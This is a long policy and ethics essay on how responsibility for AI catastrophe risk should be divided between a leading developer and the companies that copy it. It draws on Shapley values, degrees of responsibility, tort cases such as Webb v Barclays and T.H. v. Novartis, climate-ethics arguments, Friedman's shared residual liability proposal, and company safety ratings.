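| 0% | 10 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 7 and 3 |
| 1% | 9 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| 4% | 6 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 5% | 5 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 4.5 and 5.5 |

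If the follower alone would have posed a 4% risk, the same as the leader, both the but-for test and the Shapley value rank the two equally. At 5%, perhaps because it arrives a little later but takes far fewer precautions, the follower contributes more under every rule. A strong follower that would have made the same discoveries within months, as DeepSeek probably would have after o1, is closer to the 4% case than to the 1% case. A company that could do little more than copy is closer to 0%.

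Charging in order gives 4 and 6 in every row because it ignores the risk the follower would have created alone, which is convenient because nobody can observe that risk. The leader's solo risk is a little easier to imagine, since for a few months the world contains the leader's model without the follower's, but those months don't show how dangerous the world would be if the follower never arrived. Charging in order also gives the same answer whether the follower could never have built anything dangerous on its own or was a week from finishing, which seems wrong if the question is how much the leader contributed.

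This rule gives the follower a larger share than the leader only if the follower more than doubles the risk. If the total were 7%, the leader's share would still be 4 points, but the follower's would be only 3.

### If the follower could do nothing alone

The leader seems most responsible when the follower depends on it completely. The Shapley value supports this view, giving the leader 7 points and the follower 3 when the follower's solo risk is 0%.

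However, one of the two orders in that average is impossible, because a follower that can only copy cannot go first. In that order, the follower adds nothing and the leader then adds all 10 points. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, describe a version of the Shapley value, proposed by Faigle and Kern in 1992, that averages only over possible orders. Here, the leader must go first and adds 4 points, and the follower then adds 6. The fact that the follower can only copy seemed to count against the leader, but under this version it makes the follower's contribution larger.

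Algaba and van den Brink also describe a rule that treats the same dependence as a need for permission, so the follower can achieve nothing in any group without the leader. This rule keeps all the orders in the average and gives the leader 7 and the follower 3. The split would be the same even if the follower's solo risk were really 1%, because the rule assumes that the follower can't act without permission.

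The two rules differ in when they consider the follower's dependence on the leader. The permission rule considers it before anyone has acted, when the leader can prevent the whole risk by staying out, including the part the follower would add. It therefore seems fair for the leader to share that part. The ordered version considers each company's situation when its turn comes. By the time the follower decides, the leader's 4 points can no longer be removed, and the other 6 depend entirely on the follower. Both descriptions are true, and knowing more about the follower's abilities wouldn't settle which one to use. The choice depends on whether we think a company should answer for what others do with its example.

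Under the ordered version, a tiny change in the facts can also shift the shares sharply. Suppose the follower could have created a 0.1% risk alone. It could then have gone first, so both orders are possible and the rule goes back to the ordinary average. The leader's share rises from 4 to 6.95, and the follower's falls to 3.05. The rule is only reasonable when the dependence is absolute, as it is between an author and a translator, whereas an AI follower without the leader would usually just be delayed by months or years.

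Courts have settled on something in between. Ferey and Dehez discuss the English case of Webb v Barclays Bank. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been weak since she had polio as a child, tripped on a badly kept forecourt at the bank where she worked. Doctors later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the damage from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank pay for all of the first and 25% of the second, and the hospital trust pay the remaining 75%. The bank's share came to about £82,000 and the trust's to about £84,000.

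This method is a weighted Shapley value. The ordinary Shapley value would have split the cost of the amputation equally, but the court thought the doctors' negligence was much more responsible for it. If we split the follower's 6 points in the same proportions, the leader gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 points and the follower gets 4.5. The leader's share stays larger unless its part of those 6 points falls below one sixth. The weights depend on how badly each party behaved, so they bring blame into the calculation. The court could also put a separate price on the fall, because Mrs Webb fell and had treatment for years before the amputation, and nobody can make that kind of separate estimate with AI.

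### If either company alone would be enough

In the examples so far, the two companies together have created more risk than the sum of what each would create alone. Now suppose their risks overlap, so that either company alone would create the whole 10% risk, because criminals need only one sufficiently capable model and don't care who made it.

The but-for test then assigns none of the risk to either company. If the leader had stayed out, the follower would still have created the 10% risk, and if the follower had stayed out, the leader would have. In a standard legal example of this problem, two careless people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither person is responsible under the test, a result hardly anyone accepts. Charging in order gives the leader all 10 points and the follower none. The Shapley value gives each company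 5.

The legal scholar Richard Wright dealt with the fires by counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. Each fire passes this test, since each is enough without the other. But the test only determines whether someone is a cause, and we also want to know how much of a cause they are.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a way to measure a person's degree of responsibility for an event. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's conduct made the difference. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter's choice could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each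 of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

When either company alone would be enough to cause the catastrophe, the leader's conduct matters only if the follower stays out. Because that is one change, the leader's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the follower's. The Shapley value also gives an equal split, but the degrees aren't shares of a total, and the six winning voters have a combined degree of 6. Ferey and Dehez also discuss three people who lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, when any two would have been enough. The Shapley value gives each person a third of the damage, while Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of 1/2. The formula is therefore useful for deciding whether someone's conduct mattered, but it can't be used directly to divide damages.

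The answer also depends on how much detail we include. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we record only that both of them threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is not a cause at all. The hospital break-in would be similar. If we ask only whether criminals had access to a capable model, the leader and the follower may both count as causes. If we ask which model the criminals used, the follower is in Suzy's position and the leader is in Billy's. The comparison fails if the leader also helped the follower build that model, because Billy did nothing to help Suzy throw.

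A company often doesn't know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. To handle this kind of ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, suppose a company releases a dangerous model and thinks it equally likely that a rival already has one just as dangerous or that no rival does. If a catastrophe follows, the company's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame is 3/4.

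Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame is narrower than the ordinary one because, as they point out, it leaves out people's intentions and what else they could have done, both of which matter morally. They also accept that it may be fairer to judge a person by what they should have known. A company that avoided finding out how dangerous its model was should not be assigned less blame because it didn't know.

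### More than one follower

Real leaders have several followers, and duplication among the followers changes how liability is divided. Ferey and Dehez give the example of three firms that pour chemicals into a pond used to raise salmon. The fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. Under the but-for test, the first firm is liable because the fish would have lived without its chemicals. Neither smaller firm is liable, because the fish would have died even if that firm had stopped. Under the Shapley value, the first firm pays two thirds of the damage and the others pay one sixth each.

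If the AI example has a second follower, either follower can raise the risk from 4% to 10% by copying the leader. The second to do so adds nothing more, and neither creates any risk without the leader. The but-for test gives the leader 10 points and each follower none, even though the risk would be only 4% without the two followers. The Shapley value gives the leader 8 points and each follower 1. Faigle and Kern's version, which always puts the leader first, gives the leader 4 points and each follower 3.

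When there are many interchangeable followers, the Shapley value gives the leader a larger share and each follower a smaller one. This fits the idea that the leader is indispensable. But it also means that a follower's share shrinks just because other companies are doing the same thing. A regulator that relied on the but-for test instead would find that none of the followers had contributed anything.

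### What people think about going last

People's everyday judgements are another way to test the rules. The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that the more an event changes the probability of an outcome when it happens, the more people see it as a cause. This is very close to charging in order. Under her proposal, people in the two-company example would see the follower as more of a cause than the leader, because the follower raised the risk by 6 points and the leader by 4.

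Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this idea in *When contributions make a difference* by asking 41 people to judge 32 imaginary teams trying to qualify for the Olympics in a made-up sport. Each team's three athletes performed one after another, knowing how their earlier teammates had done. Each athlete scored between 0 and 10 points, and the team needed 15 to qualify. After seeing the scores in order, participants gave each athlete between 0 and 10 points of blame for a failure or credit for a success.

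Sometimes the first two athletes had already settled the result before the last one competed. In eight of the teams, all three athletes had the same score, so any difference in blame had to come from the order. When the team was already certain to fail, the last athlete received about 2 points less blame than the first two on average. When the result was still open, the difference was only about 0.1. The last athlete also received less credit for a success that was already certain.

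The researchers then repeated the experiment with 78 new participants and told them that the athletes didn't know each other's scores. The last athlete received practically the same blame as the others, even when the result was already certain. It also made no difference whether the athletes performed at the same time or in turn. So the earlier participants had excused the last athlete because she knew that her score could no longer matter, not just because she went last.

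A follower in AI usually does know what the leader has done, so people might excuse it if the leader had already created all the risk. They would have less reason to excuse it in the main example, where the follower's entry raises the risk from 4% to 10%. The experiment also showed a limit to Spellman's idea, because the last athlete received less blame for a high score than for a low one even when the team had certainly failed. People seem to care how someone would have acted if it had mattered, so a follower with poor safeguards might get little sympathy for arriving late.

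This is fairly weak evidence about AI companies. Most of the participants were volunteers from one London university, the stakes were imaginary, and athletes on a team want the same result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado admit that participants may have started from each athlete's score and adjusted their judgement a little.

Later work supports some of the general picture but does not repeat this experiment. In the three experiments in *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), people blamed a team member more for failing when a teammate whose success was also needed succeeded than when a teammate who could have made up for the failure succeeded. Blame again depended on how a person could have made a difference. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degrees of responsibility roughly match how people allocate responsibility.

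*Story order in attribution of moral responsibility* reports an experiment with 42 schoolchildren, 42 adolescents and 42 adults, in which judgements differed depending on whether people heard events in the order they happened or in reverse. An account that begins with the leader's breakthrough might therefore leave a different impression from one that begins with an attack and works back, even if the facts are identical, which is a good reason not to rely on intuition alone.

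### Choosing a rule

The but-for test is best for deciding whether to act. It measures what one company's decision changes if everyone else's conduct stays the same. Suppose that the follower will build its models whatever happens, that the leader expects to earn $8 billion by building its own, and that each point of risk costs the world $1 billion. The leader's decision to build adds 9 points, so it does more harm than good. The leader will stay out if it has to pay the full $9 billion, but it will go ahead if it pays only its Shapley share of $6.5 billion, or $4 billion under charging in order.

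But a government that charged both companies this way would collect $15 billion for a risk that costs $10 billion. Ferey and Dehez describe the same conflict in accident law. To give two successive wrongdoers the right incentives, a court may have to make them pay more in total than the victim lost, which seems unfair to them. The Shapley value weakens the incentives so that the payments add up to the loss. It is the better way to share the cost of compensation, a common insurance fund or a joint safety programme if the companies were about equally careful. If one was more careless, a weighted version is better.

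Assigning each company the risk it adds, in order of arrival, means taking whatever came earlier as given. This works for asking how much a follower's new model adds to today's danger, and some companies' safety policies use a similar comparison. It is a poor way to judge the leader, because it assigns the leader none of the risk that its example helps others create. Degrees of responsibility are most useful after a harm that several companies could each have caused, when none of them would be responsible under the but-for test.

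No one has measured the numbers these rules need for real developers. We would need to know the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, in worlds where one of the companies never built its models. Experts can offer estimates, but a precise figure, such as the leader bearing 65% of the risk, would still be a guess. Ranking two companies by the but-for test or the Shapley value takes less information, because we would only need to know which would have been more dangerous without the other. That depends on how far the follower would have got alone and how careful each company would have been.

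## Does the follower's own choice to copy relieve the leader?

Z.ai freely chose to build a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and to publish its parameters. Anthropic could therefore say that Z.ai should answer for the results, whatever Anthropic's own model had shown to be possible. The rules for dividing a shared risk can't settle whether this defence works. They measure how much each company's conduct changes the risk, so they treat a rival's decision like wind that spreads a fire. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's free choice should be treated differently from a natural event.

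### A free choice as a new beginning

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic statement of the defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person exploits it. If the second person acts freely, deliberately and with full information, and the two are not working together, Hart and Honoré think we normally treat the second person as an intervening agent and stop tracing the harm back to the first.

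The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges decided that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the other man chose to inject. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of someone choosing freely. An AI company that spends months planning and training a model is a much better example of free choice.

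Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) that without the limit, we would have to share our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, teachers and doctor. Z.ai's engineers could similarly object, with reason, if someone called GLM-5.2 Anthropic's achievement. It would be inconsistent to give Z.ai all the credit for the model's useful work but blame Anthropic for its harm. However, we do give pioneers some credit for what others build on their work, without thinking less of the people who build it, and we could treat blame similarly.

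The defence also protects followers. In the hospital break-in, the criminals chose freely after Z.ai acted, just as Z.ai chose freely after Anthropic acted. If a free choice relieves everyone who acted earlier, only the criminals are responsible. Someone who wants to relieve Anthropic and still blame Z.ai needs another difference between them. A plausible one is that Z.ai gave the criminals the tool they used, while Anthropic gave Z.ai, at most, an example and some hints. But that is a difference in how much each company helped, which would matter whether or not anyone chose freely.

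The leader's defence is stronger if the follower loses control of its own model. No criminals are involved in that case, so the follower's decision to build the model is the last human choice before the harm.

### Choices that anyone could foresee

Courts sometimes hold one person responsible for harm that another freely chose to cause. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay, even though the thief acted freely and deliberately, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

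If a rival steals a poorly guarded model, the company that built it is in the decorator's position. If the rival learned only from public releases, it is harder to say what the leader left unlocked. The answer depends partly on what made the release risky. Many lawyers hold that people should answer only for the type of harm that made their conduct risky, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this theory. Suppose someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a pedestrian has to walk beside a canal, and a passer-by pushes him in. The push is a different type of harm if the risk was that he would fall into the water, but the same type if the risk was that he would end up in the water somehow.

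The risk of releasing a powerful model can be described as the risk that the company's own customers will misuse it, or as the risk that more companies will soon have the same ability. Only the second description includes a rival's model. A leader that publicly lists racing and imitation among the dangers of AI has chosen the second description, so it can't easily say later that a follower's model was none of its concern.

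The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's test. According to du Bois-Pedain, he thought that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the connection to whoever prompted it, even if the person acted voluntarily. He also asked how strong the prompt had to be. If a slight nudge was enough, the second person's own character explains most of the act, but if it took an enormous push, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed.

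Du Bois-Pedain applies this to a woman named Wallace, who poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He spent months in a coma and woke to constant pain and permanent disfigurement. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, his home country, and doctors there granted this. His decision was careful and informed, so under Hart and Honoré's test it might have relieved Wallace of responsibility for his death. Du Bois-Pedain thinks it should not have, because only such severe suffering could have brought him to it. But the jury convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, which suggests that ordinary people do give weight to a considered choice made long after the original act.

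Feinberg's two questions lead to opposite conclusions about an AI leader. When leads last only months, a leader should expect rivals to copy it, which adds to its responsibility. But a company that already wants to build the most capable model it can afford needs very little prompting, and its decision mostly reflects its own ambitions, which reduces the leader's responsibility. DeepSeek, which had published its training algorithm before o1 came out, seems to have been in this position. Google, by contrast, kept its chatbot from the public until ChatGPT alarmed its managers in late 2022. On Feinberg's view, OpenAI therefore shares more responsibility for Google's hurried release of Bard than for DeepSeek's R1, although it foresaw neither in detail.

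### Whether one person's blame reduces another's

Even if the follower is plainly to blame, that may not reduce the leader's blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) that blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out. If two parents each forget to lock the gate to a swimming pool, each is as much to blame as a single parent who forgot would be, because each parent's blame depends on what that parent did, knew and could control. Compensation is different because victims should receive only what they lost, so one person's larger payment can reduce another's.

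Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, develops the point with an example based on the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, and knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent robber who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg thinks that Omar is fully blameworthy, and that Stringer is as blameworthy as if he had fired the gun himself, because he intended and foresaw the killing.

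Unlike Stringer, an AI leader doesn't want its rivals to copy it and would usually prefer that they failed. Blomberg says that someone who brings about another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence can also be blameworthy, but less than fully. This applies to a leader that releases its model despite expecting careless rivals to copy it, unless it has a good enough reason for doing so. Predicting the harm is therefore not enough to make the leader as blameworthy as a follower that knowingly releases a dangerous model without safeguards.

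Some philosophers object that influence over a free person is too fragile to support responsibility. For example, Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg replies that foresight matters more than fragility, and that an outcome can be very reliable if several people might bring it about. This applies well to AI. Suppose a leader has ten possible followers and each has a 30% chance of copying its model with poor safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The leader can be nearly certain that some company will do this, even though it can't predict which one.

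Blomberg accepts that the law may have good reason to stop tracing responsibility at the last free choice, because a court often can't tell what the first person foresaw. That reason is weaker when a company has published its predictions.

### Accomplices and enablers

Another question is whether the leader is an accomplice. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in a shared wrong, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman mattered much to the result. On this account, a leader that merely expects a rival to copy it is not an accomplice, because the two have no shared project. Microsoft and OpenAI came closer to a shared project when Microsoft funded OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its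 own products.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims, if the person knew, or should have known, that their own act would contribute to a wrong. One of their cases is humanitarian aid to the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Men who had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid. The aid workers did not want to help these men, but after a while they could not claim ignorance.

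For Lepora and Goodin, an accomplice's blame grows with the badness of the main wrong, the accomplice's knowledge and freedom, the size of the contribution and the extent of any shared purpose. A leader that predicts copying has plenty of knowledge and freedom but no shared purpose. The size of its contribution depends on how long the follower would have taken without the leader's work. Complicity also requires that someone else did wrong. If it was acceptable for Z.ai to publish GLM-5.2, Anthropic can't be complicit in the publication. Accusing the leader of complicity therefore means accusing the follower of doing wrong too, so complicity is a poor argument for blaming the leader alone.

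In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place enabling harm between doing harm and allowing it. A country that sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that he will use them against his people, enables the harm without attacking anyone itself. Enablers must sacrifice more than bystanders to prevent or repair the harm, but less than the people who do it. By this standard, a leader that publishes its model's parameters or a full training recipe is an enabler. A leader that only shows that a capability is possible helps its rivals much less, although it still does more than a company that never entered the field.

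### Brand-name drugs and their copies

American courts have faced a similar problem in lawsuits over generic drugs. One company develops a drug and sells it under a brand name. When the patent expires, other companies sell cheaper generic copies. A patient takes a copy, suffers a side effect that the label did not mention, and sues the company that developed the drug under a theory called innovator liability, even though that company neither made nor sold the pills.

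A California appeal court was the first to accept such a claim, in Conte v. Wyeth (2008). Elizabeth Conte had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for nearly four years and developed a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The court decided that Wyeth, which had sold the brand-name version, owed a duty of care to patients whose doctors foreseeably relied on its information about the drug, whichever version the pharmacist supplied.

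Only a few courts had followed *Conte* when the Supreme Court of California took up the question in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). In 2007 doctors gave a woman pregnant with twins a generic version of terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent an early birth. Doctors later diagnosed both children with autism. The family alleged that the drug had damaged the children's brains before birth, and that the maker of the brand-name version, Brethine, should have warned of the danger. They pointed to studies going back to the 1970s, including a 1985 experiment in which a single dose interfered with brain development in unborn rats. Novartis had already sold its rights to Brethine in 2001.

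The court allowed the family to continue with its claim. It had to assume at this stage that the family's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether terbutaline had harmed the twins or whether Novartis had been careless. It reasoned that Novartis controlled the warnings on generic copies, because federal law requires a generic drug to have the same label as the brand-name drug, and only the brand-name company can strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Novartis therefore knew for certain that any fault in its label would reappear on every copy. The court also worried that a brand-name company whose duty covered only its own customers would have little reason to keep the label up to date once a generic was available, because pharmacists then dispense the generic about 94% of the time.

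The court split four to three on another question, whether Novartis had ended its duty by selling the drug, as the law blog At the Lectern reported in *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017). The majority said that the sale did not automatically end Novartis's responsibility for a label it had written. The dissenters warned of "liability in perpetuity", according to Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale*. The lead in AI changes so often that the same dispute would arise at once. On the majority's reasoning, a company that loses the lead would still be responsible for what it did while it was ahead.

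Most courts have refused to hold brand-name drug companies liable for harm from generic copies. In Foster v. American Home Products (1994), the parents of a baby who died after taking a generic medicine sued the brand-name company, and a federal appeal court rejected the claim. The judges thought it unfair to hold the company that had paid for the research liable for a rival's product, and they believed that generic companies could improve their own warnings. The US Supreme Court rejected that belief in PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), a case about the drug metoclopramide. It held that patients generally can't sue generic companies under state law for failing to add a warning, because those companies must copy the brand-name label.

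PLIVA left many patients with nobody to sue, but most courts still did not make the brand-name company pay. West Virginia's highest court refused in McNair v. Johnson & Johnson (2018), holding that a company is not liable for a product it neither made nor sold. In Rafferty v. Merck, decided the same year in Massachusetts, a patient said that a generic prostate drug had left him with lasting sexual problems. The state's highest court feared that claims for ordinary carelessness would discourage companies from developing drugs, so it allowed claims only if the brand-name company had recklessly disregarded a risk of death or serious injury.

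Few of the reasons for making a brand-name company pay apply to an AI leader. A generic company must copy the label, but nobody requires an AI follower to copy the leader's safeguards or forbids it to add better ones. The follower can test its model more thoroughly, refuse dangerous requests or keep the parameters private. The Supreme Court of California treated this kind of freedom as important. It said that the brand-name company's duty might need reconsidering if the American drug regulator adopted a rule, then under consideration, that would let generic companies strengthen their own warnings.

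The court also counted the burden on the brand-name company as zero, because Novartis already had to keep its label accurate for its own customers, and the same warning would protect people who took the generic. An AI leader's safety work doesn't carry over to followers' models in this way. Anthropic could make Opus 4.6 safer without making GLM-5.2 any safer. To be sure of causing no harm through followers, a leader would have to hide its results or stop leading, and either would be a far greater burden than improving a label.

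O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), which the Californian judges distinguished from the Novartis case, is closer to the situation in AI. The family of a sailor who had died of an asbestos disease sued companies that had made valves and pumps for warships. The asbestos that could have harmed him came from replacement parts that other companies had made. The family argued that the defendants could have foreseen the use of those parts, but the court found that they owed no duty because they had no control over what others sold.

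A leader does have something like control over a label in a few situations. If it publishes a model's parameters and other companies build products on them, a hidden flaw will spread to those products. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because builders can sometimes remove a flaw they know about. A leader might also assure everyone that a training method is safe without good grounds. The Californian judges relied partly on an earlier case in which school officials had written a misleading recommendation for a former employee, who then molested a student at his next school. The judges thought the officials could owe a duty to a student they had never met. By the same reasoning, a leader could be responsible for careless assurances that followers trusted, even if it was not responsible for the mere fact that they followed.

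### What early emitters knew

Philosophers have debated the responsibility of pioneers more directly in the case of climate change. Britain and other early industrial countries burned coal for more than a century before most people understood that carbon dioxide was warming the planet. Countries that industrialised later did so knowing this. This difference looks like a reason to excuse the pioneers and hold the latecomers to a higher standard.

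Henry Shue rejected the excuse of ignorance in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) because he thought it confused punishment with responsibility. It would be wrong to punish people for effects they could not have known about, but we can still expect them to clean up what they caused, particularly if they grew rich in the process. Simon Caney was more sympathetic in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), arguing that making polluters pay can be unfair when they were excusably ignorant, and that the better-off should cover costs that polluters can't fairly bear. Writers on the subject often treat 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, as the latest date at which a government could plead ignorance.

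AI has no such date, because the leading companies announced the danger before they built the dangerous systems. OpenAI's founding statement warned in 2015 of how much damage AI could do if people built or used it badly. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) reports that Amodei puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median answer for an event on the scale of human extinction was 5%. These numbers are guesses and may be too high or too low. But even without an accurate estimate, a company loses the excuse of ignorance once it has good reason to take the danger seriously, and a company whose chief executive puts the risk at 10% or more clearly has good reason.

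A leader could still say that it knew about the general danger but not the particular harm. For example, it may not know how well a new model can hack before testing it. This excuse has some force when a new ability is surprising, but it is weak when followers copy the leader, because copying is easy to predict.

Followers have even less of an excuse. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it could see what models at that level could do and read the leaders' safety reports. Friedman also quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to "make Terminator real". Musk then went ahead, so at least one late entrant knew of the danger when it joined the race.

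Early emitters had an excuse because people learned of the harm a century after they began burning coal. In AI, only months separate the leader from its followers, so the argument from knowledge gives the follower slightly more blame but doesn't really excuse the leader. A company doesn't deserve more blame just for publishing its fears. A silent company has read the same warnings, and a public prediction at least gives hospitals and governments time to prepare.

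### Rules that avoid the ranking

Courts can sometimes award damages without deciding whose conduct mattered most. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't show which had made her mother's pills. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue a group of companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills. If her damages came to $1 million, a company with a 20% share would pay $200,000. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

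Market-share liability could help if investigators knew that criminals had used an AI model but could not tell which one. However, market share could stand in for harm in the case of the drug DES because every company's version was equally dangerous. Courts have often refused to apply the rule to products such as asbestos, which vary in how dangerous they are. AI models vary much more, and a company with 5% of the users might serve most of the criminals because its model refuses nothing. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model either, since people run private copies. The rule also leaves out any risk a leader adds by setting an example, because it divides responsibility only among companies whose product might have done the harm.

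Friedman's proposal would make AI companies share the cost even when everyone knows whose model was involved. He proposes this because no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Covid-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not encourage extra care. Under shared residual liability, the company that caused the harm would pay first. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, the other frontier companies would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. Friedman modelled this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an American insurance company fails.

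Suppose a company causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Three other companies, with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, cover the remaining $400 billion in proportion to their scores, paying $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. They would owe this even if they had not copied, inspired or helped the company at fault. Knowing this in advance, each company would have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and press for common standards. A leader and its followers would therefore have a financial interest in each other's safeguards.

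One objection is that companies will take more risks if their rivals share the cost. Friedman answers that the others should pay nothing until the company at fault has run out of money, so that it gains little from their help. He admits that this could bankrupt a company whose safety work everyone needs, and he suggests alternatives such as a fixed threshold, with the others' payments treated as loans. He adds that the public already bears the cost when a company can't pay, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object to recklessness. This is a good answer if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but it is weaker for models that a rival keeps secret until release.

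The scheme also makes the ranking of companies depend on the formula for riskiness. Friedman suggests calculating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly track size, so a careful leader could owe several times as much as a small, careless follower. Including the quality of each company's safeguards would be fairer, but somebody would have to judge that quality.

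Another problem is who would belong to the scheme, which *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* leaves to Friedman's full paper. An American law could not easily make Z.ai or DeepSeek pay. If the scheme covered their models, American companies would pay for harm done by rivals that they can't inspect or discipline. If it did not, the hospital would get nothing from the scheme after an attack with GLM-5.2.

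## Do followers take fewer precautions?

Several organisations grade AI companies' safeguards or test how easily criminals can get help from the companies' models. The results matter for assigning blame, because the main complaint about followers is that they are careless.

Suppose a leader's model could help criminals with 100 serious attacks a year, and the company's refusals, filters and monitoring stop 90 of them. A follower matches the model four months later, but its safeguards stop only 40. Ten attacks succeed with the leader's model and 60 with the follower's, so the follower's model does six times as much harm even though the follower invented nothing. The leader's example doesn't explain the difference, because the follower could have built better safeguards. This argument is weaker if followers are about as careful as leaders, or if the leader's model is dangerous in ways that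 its safeguards don't address.

### Ratings of the companies

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

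*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, covers only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangers they will test for and what they will do about them. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on any subject it did not mention, and phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

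The table sets these scores beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition.

| Company | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | None published |
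| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | None published |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | None published |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |

The three companies that have recently traded the lead are also the top three in both editions of the index, and the largest gap between adjacent companies in the 2026 ranking is between Google and Meta. The average score of the five other companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84, while the top three's scores barely changed. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the grading, since the institute added two indicators and a new expert.

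Followers differ a great deal, though. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, and it pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had promised to share. Grok 4's hacking ability was above specific danger levels in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, left those levels out.

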